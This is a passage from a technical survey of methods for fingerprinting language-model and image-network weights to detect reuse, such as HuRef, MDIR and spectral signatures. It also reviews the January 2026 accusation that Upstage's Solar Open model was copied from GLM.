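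A more serious problem is that the entries have to line up. A developer can usually reorder a layer's neurons and adjust the next layer to match without changing how the model works. SimHash will then treat the original and reordered raw tensors as unrelated. An auditor can avoid this by hashing a vector that is derived from the weights but unaffected by such changes. Another option is to hash statistics of each layer, such as how lopsided its weight distribution is. These statistics do not depend on the order of the weights, but they discard most of the information that distinguishes one network from another.

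### Perceptual hashes for image networks

Researchers working on image networks have mostly hashed weights using layer statistics or learned features, mainly to catch pirated models. They call the results perceptual hashes, after the codes that help search engines find resized or edited copies of a picture. The survey *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (2023) describes two early examples. Chen and colleagues selected the most important weights and measured how far their distribution differed from a normal distribution. Xiong and colleagues trained a neural network to produce similar codes for copies and different codes for separately trained models, and added a second hash to locate altered weights.

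Xiong and colleagues' method often mistook unrelated models for copies. In *Graph-Embedded Structure-Aware Perceptual Hashing for Neural Network Protection and Piracy Detection* (CVPR 2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues tried to fix this by hashing the architecture along with the weights. One neural network computes a 128-bit code from a graph of the model's layers and connections. Another computes a 50-bit code from the weights, and a final layer merges the two into a 100-bit code.

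The team trained the weight-hashing network on common image architectures such as ResNet and VGG, and included 325 models from a public library in their tests. They checked for false alarms on 1,000 random pairs of models. For the pruning tests, they removed between 10% and 90% of the weights.

| Test | Distance limit | Liu and colleagues | Xiong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unrelated pairs | 0.1 | 2.69% | 9.50% |
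| False alarms on unrelated pairs | 0.5 | 10.45% | 17.46% |
| Fine-tuned copies detected | 0.1 | 100% | 96.88% |
| Copies without their smallest weights detected | 0.1 | 100% | 96.35% |
| Randomly pruned copies detected | 0.1 | 100% | 95.50% |

Copies with random noise added to their weights were harder to detect. With the strongest noise added to half the weights, the method detected 60% of copies at a limit of 0.1 and 93% at 0.5, but the higher limit raised the false alarm rate above 10%.

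Even a 2.69% false match rate is far too high for searching a large registry, since it would mean about 80,000 false matches among 3 million models. The paper defines distance as the average squared difference between bits, which cannot exceed 1, yet it lists distances of up to 375. The tests probably compared the network's outputs before rounding them to bits, so the error rates may not hold for a true 100-bit code.

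Yang and Chen (2025), in *Lightweight CNN Model Hashing with Higher-Order Statistics and Chaotic Mapping*, wanted a hash that needs no trained network and does not assume normally distributed weights. Their method, published in October 2025, keeps the largest sixteenth of the weights, divides them into segments, and calculates two statistics for each segment. Skewness measures how lopsided a distribution is, and kurtosis how heavy its tails are:

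skewness = average of ((x − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((x − μ)/σ)⁴

Here μ is the segment's mean and σ its standard deviation. The method adds the number of convolutional layers (the main kind in these networks) and each layer's share of the parameters. It then converts everything into a 484-bit code and scrambles the code with a secret key. It treats two models as related if the weighted fraction of differing bits is below 0.32.

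Yang and Chen tested eight small image networks, which they trained so that the weights would not follow a normal distribution. All pairs of different networks scored above the limit, and the closest pair scored 0.3485. Fine-tuned versions stayed below the limit, as did pruned versions with less than 70% of their weights removed. Chen and colleagues' older hash failed on the fine-tuned versions. The new hash took about a second per model on an ordinary processor. A separate hash, built to react to tiny changes, located at least 99% of altered blocks of weights.

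Most surprisingly, the codes of distilled student networks also stayed below the limit in Yang and Chen's test. Each student had the same architecture as its teacher, but if it started from random weights, as is usual, its weights did not come from the teacher's. The similar codes may therefore reflect the architecture and the way of training. Checking this would require independently trained networks with the same architecture, but the two networks in every unrelated pair had different architectures. The same was probably true of most of Liu and colleagues' random pairs. An auditor can already compare architectures by reading the configuration file, and needs a hash mainly to tell apart models with the same architecture.

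Neither method has a formula like θ/π that predicts its error rate, so only tests on realistic models can show how reliable it is. Both teams tested only image networks, and Liu and colleagues leave large language models to future work.

### Xu and Sheng's refusal vectors

In *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, Xu and Sheng (2026) apply SimHash to a derived vector. They build on earlier research which found that a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests corresponds to a direction in its activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a prompt.

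Xu and Sheng ran each model on about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts. At each layer, they averaged each group's activations at the last position of the prompt and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. They scaled each difference to length 1, averaged over the middle 90% of the layers, and scaled the result to length 1 again, which gave one vector per model. Using only 500 prompts gave nearly the same vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.98.

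They tested seven base models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, along with popular derivatives from Hugging Face.

| Change to the base model | Cosine similarity to the base |
|---|---|
| Quantization | 0.966–0.993 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.795–0.961 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.681–0.934 |
| Merging | 0.669–0.785 |

Eight independently trained models of about 7 billion parameters had cosine similarities between −0.02 and 0.03. The gap between related and unrelated models is wide, although Xu and Sheng overstate it when they write that standard derivatives exceed 0.80.

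In the largest test, Xu and Sheng compared 76 derivatives with six base families, and the method assigned every one to the correct family. The test was fairly easy because it included only quantized, adapted, fine-tuned and merged models that belonged to one of the six families. The base models also differ in width. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's activation vectors have 3,584 entries and Llama 3.1 8B's have 4,096. Width alone would rule out several families, and they do not explain how they compared vectors of different lengths. To handle models from outside the registry, they suggest rejecting any match with a similarity below 0.2, which would correctly reject all the pairs among the eight independent models.

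Xu and Sheng tested more drastic changes separately, using one pruned and one distilled relative of Llama 3.1 8B. The table below compares these two models and three other derivatives with a quantized copy of the same base, and checks the reported SimHash scores against the formula. Xu and Sheng rescale the fraction of matching bits so that unrelated models score about 0, which makes the expected score 1 − 2θ/π.

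| Derivative | Cosine similarity | Score predicted by the formula | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 0.950 | 0.80 | 0.781 |
| Merged | 0.770 | 0.56 | 0.484 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.728 | 0.52 | 0.547 |
| Distilled | 0.568 | 0.38 | 0.203 |
| Pruned | 0.295 | 0.19 | 0.156 |

The reported scores roughly follow the formula, but they vary more than expected for the 512-bit code that Xu and Sheng describe. Every score in this comparison is a multiple of 1/64, as a 128-bit code would produce. The independent models' scores have a typical distance from zero of 0.083, close to the 0.088 expected with 128 bits and about twice the 0.044 expected with 512.

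The short code makes the pruned model harder to identify. Its cosine similarity of 0.295 is well above that of any unrelated pair, but its SimHash score of 0.156 is below the suggested limit of 0.2 and barely above the 0.125 that one unrelated pair reached. A longer code would better separate the pruned model from unrelated ones.

DeepSeek made the distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, by fine-tuning Llama on text from a larger model, so its weights descend from Llama's. Its result therefore does not show whether the method can recognise a student model trained from random initial weights.

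Xu and Sheng also tested two jailbroken models, which had been altered to stop refusing harmful requests. The models' cosine similarities were 0.475 and 0.502, and their SimHash scores were 0.256 and 0.287. Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could reveal tampering with a model's safety training while still identifying its family. Two models are weak evidence for this, and the distilled model scored only slightly higher even though nobody had tried to remove its refusals. Both jailbroken models are versions of Llama 3, but the list of base models includes only Llama 3.1, so some of the drop may come from comparing different releases.

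This method requires running the model, unlike the others here, so it is not a pure weight fingerprint. It also cannot identify an image encoder or an embedding table on its own, because neither produces refusals. Xu and Sheng sketch a way for developers to prove that they computed the hash from their real weights without revealing those weights, but have not built it. They acknowledge that someone who knows the method might train a model specifically to change its refusal vector. In a comparison on 48 derivatives, their method identified every family, but so did HuRef, an earlier fingerprint computed from the weights.

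## Fingerprints that survive fine-tuning, quantization and merging

Ordinary changes hardly affect the direction of a model's weight vector. Quantization to 4 bits in blocks of 64 weights typically adds rounding errors about a tenth as large as the weights, which leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with the original. Merging also changes the direction little if both parents descend from the same base. If the base's weights are W and the parents' are W + Δ₁ and W + Δ₂, the parents' average is W + (Δ₁ + Δ₂)/2, which is never further from W than the more distant parent.

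Fine-tuning has a similarly small effect. *HuRef* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B, from Meta's first Llama series, with ten of its derivatives, some of them trained to handle a new language or images. The raw weights of every derivative had a cosine similarity of at least 0.995 with the original's. Four independently trained models of the same size scored 0.015 or less.

Comparing raw weights position by position works well when nobody has tried to disguise the derived model. It fails if somebody has rearranged the weights, because many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function.

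### Different weights, same network

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units (neurons), A and B:

A = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂)

B = max(0, 3x₁ − x₂)

output = A − B

For the inputs (1, 1), hidden unit A is 3, hidden unit B is 2 and the output is 1. Listing the weights into A, then the weights into B, then the weights out of A and B gives the vector (1, 2, 3, −1, 1, −1). If a developer stores B before A, the vector becomes (3, −1, 1, 2, −1, 1). The output is the same for every input, but the cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0. A layer with 4,096 hidden units has 4,096! possible orders, a number with about 13,000 digits.

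A developer can also rescale the weights. Doubling both weights into A and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, 2z) = 2 × max(0, z). Many language models use smoother functions that lack this property, but they also multiply two sets of hidden values together, so a developer can scale one set and undo the scaling in the next matrix.

Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which alternate feed-forward layers, like the one above, with attention layers. Attention lets the model draw on earlier tokens (pieces of text) when it processes a new one. The layer multiplies each token's vector by a query matrix Q and a key matrix K. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token takes from the second:

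score = (xQ)(yK)ᵀ = xQKᵀyᵀ

Here x and y are the two tokens' vectors, and ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Suppose a developer picks a rotation matrix R, for which RRᵀ is the identity matrix I, and replaces Q with QR and K with KR. Then:

(QR)(KR)ᵀ = QRRᵀKᵀ = QKᵀ

Rotating all queries and keys together leaves their dot products unchanged. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 1) have a dot product of 5. After a quarter turn they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), whose dot product is still 5. Q and K may look nothing like the originals, but their product QKᵀ is the same. This makes QKᵀ an invariant, a quantity that stays the same under every transformation of a given kind.

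Real models allow less freedom than this. Most have several attention heads that work separately, and they turn queries and keys by an amount that depends on each token's position. The developer can use only rotations that fit this structure, though there are still infinitely many.

### HuRef and invariant products

The product QKᵀ still depends on the order of the entries in the token vectors. A developer can reorder those entries too, as long as every later matrix that uses them follows the same order. If P is the matrix that does the reordering, the embedding table X becomes XP, Q becomes PᵀQ and K becomes PᵀK. HuRef cancels P by multiplying by the embeddings on both sides:

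M = XQKᵀXᵀ

Since PPᵀ = I, the rearranged model has the same M. Each entry of M is one token's attention score for another if their embeddings went straight into that layer. Zeng and colleagues build a second invariant, XVOXᵀ, from the attention layer's two other matrices, and a third, XW₁W₂Xᵀ, from the matrices before and after the hidden units in the feed-forward layer.

X contains only a selection of tokens. The software counts how often each token occurs in a large standard collection of text, discards those that never occur, and keeps a fixed number of the rarest. Discarding the tokens that never occur removes most of those that a developer has added, and the software keeps the rarest of the rest because they change least in later training. Each fingerprint consists of six square matrices, three from each of the last two layers. The software compares two models by taking the cosine similarity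 of their matrices.

| Model compared with LLaMA-7B | Raw weights | Invariants |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (fine-tuned) | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Vicuna (fine-tuned) | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| Chinese-LLaMA (further training in Chinese) | 0.997 | 0.936 |
| Chinese-Alpaca (further training in Chinese) | 0.995 | 0.914 |
| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Llama 2 (independent) | 0.015 | 0.032 |

The two Chinese models score lower on the invariants than on the raw weights, probably because multiplying several matrices compounds the changes in each. They still score far above the independent models.

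Zeng and colleagues also tried to remove the fingerprint by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B with an added penalty for keeping its weights close to their original direction. As the cosine similarity fell, the model's average performance on eight standard tests dropped to the level of random guessing. This is good evidence that continued training cannot easily erase the direction. However, a simple rearrangement of the weights can change the direction without reducing performance, so the invariants are necessary.

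The fingerprint is published as a picture of a dog. An encoder turns the invariants into a vector, and an image generator turns the vector into the picture, so that related models get similar dogs and the developer does not have to reveal the matrices. An auditor with access to the invariants has no reason to use the pictures. Zeng and colleagues tested the pictures with 72 college-educated people, who each answered 51 questions, and report that 94.74% of the answers were correct. They acknowledge that the generator sometimes produces similar dogs for unrelated models.

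Later comparisons mostly confirm that HuRef works. In Xu and Sheng's comparison, it identified every family, while two watermarking methods got the expected secret answer in only 52% and 58% of cases. In another test, discussed below, an adapted version separated 15 related pairs, including quantized and pruned models, from 14 unrelated ones without error. Other researchers used HuRef to score 27 unrelated pairs. Of these, 26 scored between −0.10 and 0.09, but the pair of Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B scored 0.38. HuRef also has trouble with models of different depths, because their last two layers may not correspond.

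### Aligning the units before comparing them

Software can work out how the units were reordered and reverse it, instead of looking for a quantity that ignores their order. This is an assignment problem, in which the software scores the similarity of every pair of units, one from each model, and finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm does this for n units in at most about n³ steps, without trying all n! pairings.

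Zeng (2026), in *AWM*, combines assignment with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). AWM compares attention matrices, and uses assignment to match layers as well. For two matrices X and Y whose columns each have a mean of zero, the basic formula is:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is equivalent to the cosine similarity between two tables, one containing the dot products of every pair of rows of X and the other containing the same for Y. Rotating the columns of X leaves its table unchanged, since (XR)(XR)ᵀ = XXᵀ, so CKA can be computed without finding R. AWM uses a version that corrects for the positive score unrelated matrices get by chance.

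AWM correctly classified all 60 related and all 90 unrelated model pairs in its test, which covered six kinds of further training and modification. A comparison takes under 30 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090, a gaming graphics card.

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, take a more geometric approach, abbreviated MDIR. The software starts with the two models' embedding tables, E and E′, and keeps only the tokens that both models share. It then finds the rotation or reflection U that brings the first table as close as possible to the second:

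minimize ‖E′ − EUᵀ‖

The solution comes from the polar decomposition, a standard calculation that splits the matrix E′ᵀE into a rotation (or reflection), U, and a stretch. MDIR keeps U and discards the stretch. U is close to the identity matrix if nobody has reordered the derivative's embedding entries, and close to a matrix with a single 1 in each row and column if somebody has. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing P that selects the entries of U with the largest sum, c, which is the score. For embeddings of width n, a perfect match gives c = n. MDIR converts c into a p-value, the chance that unrelated models would match this well, and goes on to the other matrices if the embeddings match.

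Rotating all of a model's internal vectors together does not change its output, so the training signal never pushes the weights in that direction. In theory, a derived model should therefore keep the orientation that its base model got from its random starting weights, and the method relies on this. The argument is exact for some training algorithms but not for the widely used AdamW. Zhang and Goldstein report that the method still works on models trained with AdamW on trillions of additional tokens.

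The argument was tested by training four models with 291 million parameters each, using two sets of random starting values and two datasets. Two models matched if and only if they had the same starting values, regardless of their training data. Similar training data should therefore not cause a false match in an audit, but a match can come from shared starting values rather than a trained parent model.

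On the LeaFBench benchmark, MDIR classified every pair correctly, while HuRef was 99.2% accurate and REEF, which compares activations, was 89.2% accurate. In another test on 25 models, MDIR found all the known relationships, including those between Llama 3.1 and the Llama 3.2 models that Meta made by pruning it, and between smaller models and the larger ones that Alibaba built from copies of them.

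Reuse is harder to detect when the developer changes the tokenizer, because they have to train a new embedding table. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B with zeros and trained the model with a different tokenizer. After 1.64 billion tokens, MDIR found no significant match between the old and new tables and paired 110 of the 896 embedding entries correctly. It paired 828 correctly after 3.28 billion tokens and all 896 after 4.82 billion. An auditor who finds no match in a recently replaced embedding table should check the other matrices too.

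Zhang and Goldstein also added random noise to the embedding table of Llama-3.2-3B. When the noise was as large as the weights, the cosine similarity of the raw weights fell to 0.71, but the score was still 99% of its maximum. The same noise cut the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options, from 54% to 26%, which is close to guessing, so it made the model useless without hiding its origin.

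### Singular values

Any matrix acts on a vector by rotating or reflecting it, stretching it by a different factor along each axis, and then rotating or reflecting it again. The stretching factors are the matrix's singular values. Rotating or reordering the rows or columns changes only the first and last steps, so the singular values stay the same. In the two-unit network, the matrix of weights into A and B has singular values 3.19 and 2.19, whichever unit comes first.

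However, some harmless changes do alter singular values. Doubling the weights into A changes them to 4.51 and 3.10, even if the next layer undoes the doubling. Three papers from 2026 build fingerprints from singular values in different ways.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, measure how quickly the largest values tail off. They square the singular values, sort them from smallest (λ₁) to largest (λₙ), and take the top half, so that k = n/2:

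α = 1 + k / Σ ln(λᵢ / λₙ₋ₖ)

The sum runs over the k largest values. If the squared values are 1, 2, 4 and 8 and k is 2, the sum is ln(4/2) + ln(8/2) = 2.08, so α = 1 + 2/2.08 = 1.96. Multiplying the matrix by a constant doesn't change the ratios, so α stays the same. The software calculates α for seven matrices in each layer, which gives a 32-layer model a fingerprint of 224 numbers. Computing the fingerprint of Llama-2-7B took 337 seconds on an NVIDIA L40, a data-centre graphics card. To compare two models, the software ranks each model's layers by α for each kind of matrix, correlates the two rankings, and averages the seven correlations.

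Zhang and colleagues correctly matched 126 of 128 derivatives (98.44%) to their base models, choosing from eight candidates. Most of the confusion was between two versions of the same Mistral model. Reordering the hidden units reduced the cosine similarity of the raw weights to 0 but did not change the fingerprint.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and six fine-tuned versions | 0.97–0.99 |
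| Llama-2-7B with 30% or 50% of its weights removed | 0.89 |
| Llama-2-7B with 70% of its weights removed | 0.40 |
| A merged model and its three parents | 0.80–0.87 |
| Llama-2-7B and the original LLaMA-7B | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B and five other unrelated models | 0.60–0.77 |

Llama-2-7B and LLaMA-7B had separate training runs, yet their similarity is 0.92, higher than the scores of the merged model and the pruned ones. Choosing the nearest of eight families works as long as the true base is among them, but no single threshold would accept all the derived models and reject LLaMA-7B. For the same reason, the similarity of 0.91 between Qwen2.5-14B and Pangu Pro MoE, a Huawei model, would not settle the latter's origin by itself. Zhang and colleagues describe Pangu Pro MoE as derived from the Qwen2.5-14B family, while Zhang and Goldstein list its origin as unclear.

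Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, use a simpler summary, the square root of the sum of the squared singular values:

t(W) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²)

For each weight matrix, t equals the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so it can be computed without finding any singular values. For each kind of matrix, the method lists t from the first layer to the last in both models, stretches the shorter list if the models have different depths, and computes the correlation between the two lists. The similarity score, called Trace, is the average of these correlations over seven kinds of matrix.

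All 20 pairs with a shared base scored at least 0.997. Pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, scored between 0.45 and 0.93, and independent pairs averaged 0.31. Chen and colleagues count more than 110 pairs, but these are 57 pairs of real models plus a copy of each pair with slight noise added. The noise made little difference to pairs with a shared base, but it cut the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B from 0.62 to 0.03. Scores for models in the same series therefore look less reliable.

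Chen and colleagues criticize AWM for giving most pairs of models from the same series scores near zero. For an auditor tracing weights, those low scores are correct if each model size was trained separately. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model from the same company, scored 0.67, while no other same-series pair exceeded 0.09, so these two models may share some weights.

Trace does not show how much a derivative has changed, because nearly all derivatives score close to 1. To measure the amount of change, Chen and colleagues compare the directions that each matrix stretches most. They take the 256 strongest directions in each model, find the three that line up worst, and average the results from the three worst layers. The score was 0.976 after fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on a tenth of the Alpaca instruction dataset and 0.889 after fine-tuning on the full dataset. But it was only 0.357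 after 4-bit quantization of Qwen2.5-7B, although quantization usually has little effect on behaviour. The score therefore measures change in the weights and cannot replace a test of the model's behaviour.

The most recent of the three, He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, uses only the gate matrix, which controls how strongly each hidden unit in a feed-forward layer contributes. The software takes the 128 largest singular values and divides each by their total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on. It then computes:

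f = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The value f is roughly the number of directions that matter in a matrix. If a matrix has two equal singular values, f is 2, and if one is far larger than the other, f is close to 1. For the matrix in the two-unit example, f is 1.97. The software averages f within each of eight groups of neighbouring layers, so a model's fingerprint is eight numbers. The similarity of two models is the squared correlation between their fingerprints.

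In a first test on 29 pairs, nine ordinary derivatives scored at least 0.97, and six quantized, pruned or otherwise modified models scored at least 0.91, including one that had lost six of its 32 layers to pruning. No unrelated pair scored above 0.23. The method did less well in a larger test on 120 pairs. With 64 singular values and a threshold of 0.9, it found 27 of 30 related pairs and wrongly matched 4 of 90 unrelated ones, a false match rate that would be a serious burden in a large registry. He and colleagues did not test merged models.

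### The spread of weights in each layer

One of the cheapest fingerprints uses no matrix algebra at all. Yoon and colleagues proposed it in 2025 as an "intrinsic fingerprint", and later papers call it PDF, for parameter distribution fingerprint. The software computes the standard deviation of the weights in each layer's attention matrices:

s = √(average of (w − μ)²)

Here μ is the mean weight. Listing s from the first layer to the last gives a curve, and the similarity of two models is the correlation between their curves. Reordering the units does not affect the result.

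Zhang and Goldstein report that PDF had an accuracy of 99.6% on LeaFBench, slightly above HuRef's. But the gap between its scores for related and unrelated models is narrow. In tests by Chen and colleagues, pairs with a shared base had correlations of at least 0.997, while Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, which are unrelated, had a correlation of 0.956, and Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B had one of 0.986. Many Transformers seem to develop a similar pattern of larger and smaller weights from layer to layer, so a correlation of 0.95 is little evidence that two models share a base.

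PDF and Trace measure almost the same thing. If a matrix has N weights with a mean of about zero, t(W) is s√N, and constant factors like √N don't affect a correlation. Their scores probably differ mostly because the two methods use different matrices and combine them differently.

### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026 Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that combines several measurements similar to those above. It can compare two models or search a database for a model's closest relatives. The database covers about 150 base models from more than 45 families, ranging from 135 million to over 70 billion parameters. The tool runs on an ordinary processor and saves the features it extracts so they can be reused in later comparisons.

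The kit works in two stages. It first compares the configuration files, and according to Cisco, it can classify two models with identical specifications as related within milliseconds. If the files are ambiguous, it then examines the weights. Unrelated models can have identical configuration files, so an auditor who has to defend a conclusion should always insist on the second stage.

The second stage computes five signals from the weights:

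- Embedding anchor similarity compares the geometric relationships between token embeddings.
- Embedding norm distribution compares the lengths of the embeddings, which partly reflect how common each word is.
- The norm layer fingerprint compares the small layers that keep a model's internal values at a steady size. Fine-tuning hardly changes them.
- The layer energy profile compares how the overall size of the weights varies from layer to layer, much like Trace.
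- Weight-value cosine compares the weights of a sample of matching layers directly.

The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1, with 0.70 as the threshold for calling two models related. If it cannot compute a signal, for example because the models have different numbers of layers, the other signals count for more. Reordering the hidden units would lower the weight-value cosine but should not affect the two embedding signals or the energy profile. The kit also compares tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score because unrelated models can share a tokenizer.

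Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models and reports four mistakes, an accuracy of 96.4%. The kit recognized every fine-tuned and quantized model, including those that another organization had released under a new name. It also correctly classified Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA as unrelated, although they share an architecture.

The four mistakes all involved drastic changes, so they were presumably related pairs that the kit missed. If so, it found 51 of 55 relatives, or 93%, and made no false matches. In some of these cases, developers had distilled a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one half as wide, and in others they had rebuilt the vocabulary and continued training on specialist text. Cisco calls these "fundamental limits of pairwise weight comparison". That is fair for a distilled student that inherited no weights, since the kit has nothing to find. It is too pessimistic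 for rebuilt vocabularies, because MDIR found the link in a model with a new tokenizer after enough training.

### What each method survives

In the table below, "yes" means related models still scored clearly above unrelated ones in the reported tests, and a dash means the tests described above give no separate result. The papers used different models and limits, so readers cannot use the table to rank the methods. The costs are not directly comparable either.

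The distillation column needs care because the distilled models in these tests were fine-tuned from base models and inherited their weights. Chen and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, as did He and colleagues, while Xu and Sheng tested a distilled Llama model. None of these tests links a teacher to a student that started from random weights.

Deliberate disguise is a harder case than ordinary modification, because somebody who knows which numbers a fingerprint uses can aim changes at them.

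| Method | Fine-tuning | Long further training | Quantization | Merging | Pruning | Distillation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuRef | Yes | Yes, with lower scores | Yes | – | Yes | Fine-tuned student only | Products of matrices from two layers |
| AWM | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Under 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card |
| MDIR | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | One pair of matrices at a time, on modest hardware |
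| Tail exponent α | Yes | Yes | – | Unclear | Unclear up to 50%, no at 70% | – | 337 seconds on a data-centre graphics card |
| Trace | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to 30% | Fine-tuned student only | One pass over the weights |
| Gate-matrix entropy | Yes | – | Yes | Not tested | Yes | Fine-tuned student only | Singular values of one matrix per layer |
| PDF | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | One pass over the attention weights |
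| Cisco's kit | Yes | Yes, but can miss a rebuilt vocabulary | Yes | Merged adapters only | – | Missed much smaller students | Runs on an ordinary processor |

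## Deciding whether a match is real

A similarity score is evidence of reuse only if independently trained models rarely score as high, and how often they do depends on the method. Chen and colleagues compared pairs of independently trained models with several fingerprints. AWM and HuRef gave scores near 0, while PDF, which correlates the spread of weights from layer to layer, consistently gave high scores. A score of 0.9 is therefore strong evidence of a common origin if it comes from AWM or HuRef, but weak evidence if it comes from PDF.

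In January 2026, a public accusation against a South Korean company fell apart because the accuser had misjudged how similar unrelated models look.

### The Solar Open accusation

Solar Open 100B is a language model from the start-up Upstage, with about 100 billion parameters. Upstage built it for a government project to develop Korean foundation models, which will cost more than 200 billion won over five years, and presented it on December 30, 2025 as trained from scratch. On January 1, Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another Korean company, Sionic AI, alleged that it was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. (Dong-A Ilbo dates the post to December 31.)

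Ko had compared the two models' normalization weights, which rescale the values passing through each layer, and found a cosine similarity of 0.989. According to Dong-A Ilbo, Ko expected only about 0.38 from independently trained models and thought a chance match practically impossible. Ko concluded that Upstage had taken these layers from GLM and retrained the rest. ZDNet Korea describes a second argument that corresponding layers of Solar and GLM were more alike than different layers within one model. This is the wrong comparison, because unrelated models might also have similar normalization weights at the same depth. Ko needed to check for this by comparing the same layers in models known to be unrelated.

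Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, denied the claim two hours later and invited Ko and others to a public session the next day. At the session, Kim called the match "a statistical illusion", Digital Today reported. Other models, such as Llama 3 8B and Phi-3.5-MoE, also gave cosine similarities of about 0.99. When Upstage used the Pearson correlation instead, the similarity between Solar and GLM was close to 0. Kyunghyun Cho, a professor at New York University, agreed that correlation was the more reasonable measure, because nearly all developers start normalization weights at the same standard values.

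Normalization weights are the scaling factors mentioned earlier, which stay close to 1. Take two short lists that have nothing in common except this:

x = (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1)

y = (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1)

The lists (0.9, 1.1, 0.9, 1.1) and (0.9, 0.9, 1.1, 1.1) have a dot product of 0.81 + 0.99 + 0.99 + 1.21 = 4.00, and each has a squared length of 4.04. Their cosine similarity is therefore 4.00/4.04, or 0.99. The Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity after subtracting each list's mean, which is 1 for both. This leaves (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1), whose dot product is 0, so the correlation is 0.

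For two long lists with the same mean μ, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ:

cosine similarity = (μ² + ρσ²) / (μ² + σ²)

If μ is 1 and σ is 0.1, independent weights score 1/1.01, or about 0.99, and identical weights score 1, a difference of only about 0.01. Unrelated weights with a standard deviation of about 0.105 would score 0.989, the same as Ko's figure.

The low correlation also counts against Ko's claim. Fine-tuning hardly changes normalization weights, so a fine-tuned copy of GLM should have kept a correlation near 1. Somebody could lower the correlation by reordering the model's internal values, but Ko did not allege that. PDF's high scores for unrelated models show that correlation isn't always reliable either.

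Some of Upstage's other arguments were weaker. Kim said that normalization weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. This doesn't follow, because Ko's score did not measure the other weights, and a small set of weights can still be a useful fingerprint. According to ZDNet Korea, Kim also said that the two tokenizers shared only 41% of their vocabulary, while models in the same family usually share 70%. But a developer can replace the tokenizer of a copied model.

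Upstage also showed training records that companies normally keep private, including saved checkpoints and a graph of the model's loss, which measures its prediction error. A model trained from random values starts with a high loss, while a fine-tuned copy starts with a low one. These records are more direct evidence of how Upstage trained the model than a comparison of the finished weights. But they came from the accused company, and a dishonest developer could fake a graph. Faking a series of checkpoints would be harder, because outsiders could compare each one with GLM.

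By January 2, Ko's report was no longer online. The newspaper Asia Economy reported that Ko now attributed the similar distributions of the two models' embeddings to nearly identical architectures and training code. Ko had in effect dropped the claim about copied weights but still alleged that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without credit. Kim called this impossible because outsiders had no access to that code. On January 3, Ko apologized for how abruptly the accusation had become public, without withdrawing the claim about the code.

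### A test with exact p-values

Upstage needed other companies' models as controls to show how unrelated weights score. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) showed how to make controls from the model being examined. They try to reject the null hypothesis that the two models started from independent random values. This hypothesis can be true even if the models trained on the same data or one learned to imitate the other's outputs.

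The controls are copies of the first model with its hidden units in a different order. The random starting values and ordinary training algorithms treat all hidden unit positions alike, so the training run was just as likely to produce the same model with its units in any other order. Zhu and colleagues call the reordered models exchangeable copies, and software can make them without any training.

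A second model that is independent of the first has no reason to match the original order better than a shuffled one. A fine-tuned derivative does, because its hidden units usually stay where they were in the base model. The software computes the similarity between the second model and the original, and then between the second model and each of T shuffled copies. If k copies score at least as high as the original, then:

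p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

If the models are independent, the original is equally likely to take any place in a ranking with 99 copies. It would rank first once in 100 times, so a first-place result has an exact p-value of 0.01. This is not the probability that the models are unrelated, and it does not measure how much they share.

Comparison with shuffled copies would also have exposed the problem with Ko's score. Shuffling a list of normalization weights changes neither its mean nor its standard deviation, so most shuffled copies of GLM's weights would also have had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with Solar's. A raw score that is misleading on its own can still work well in this test. Earlier researchers had found that the plain distance between two models' weights was sometimes larger for related pairs than for unrelated ones. When Zhu and colleagues compared that distance with the distances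 for shuffled copies, they could reliably tell related pairs from unrelated ones.

To get a p-value below one in a million, this method needs a million copies. A faster version pairs each hidden unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, using the assignment method described earlier, and checks whether the pairing follows the original order. It measures this with Spearman's rank correlation:

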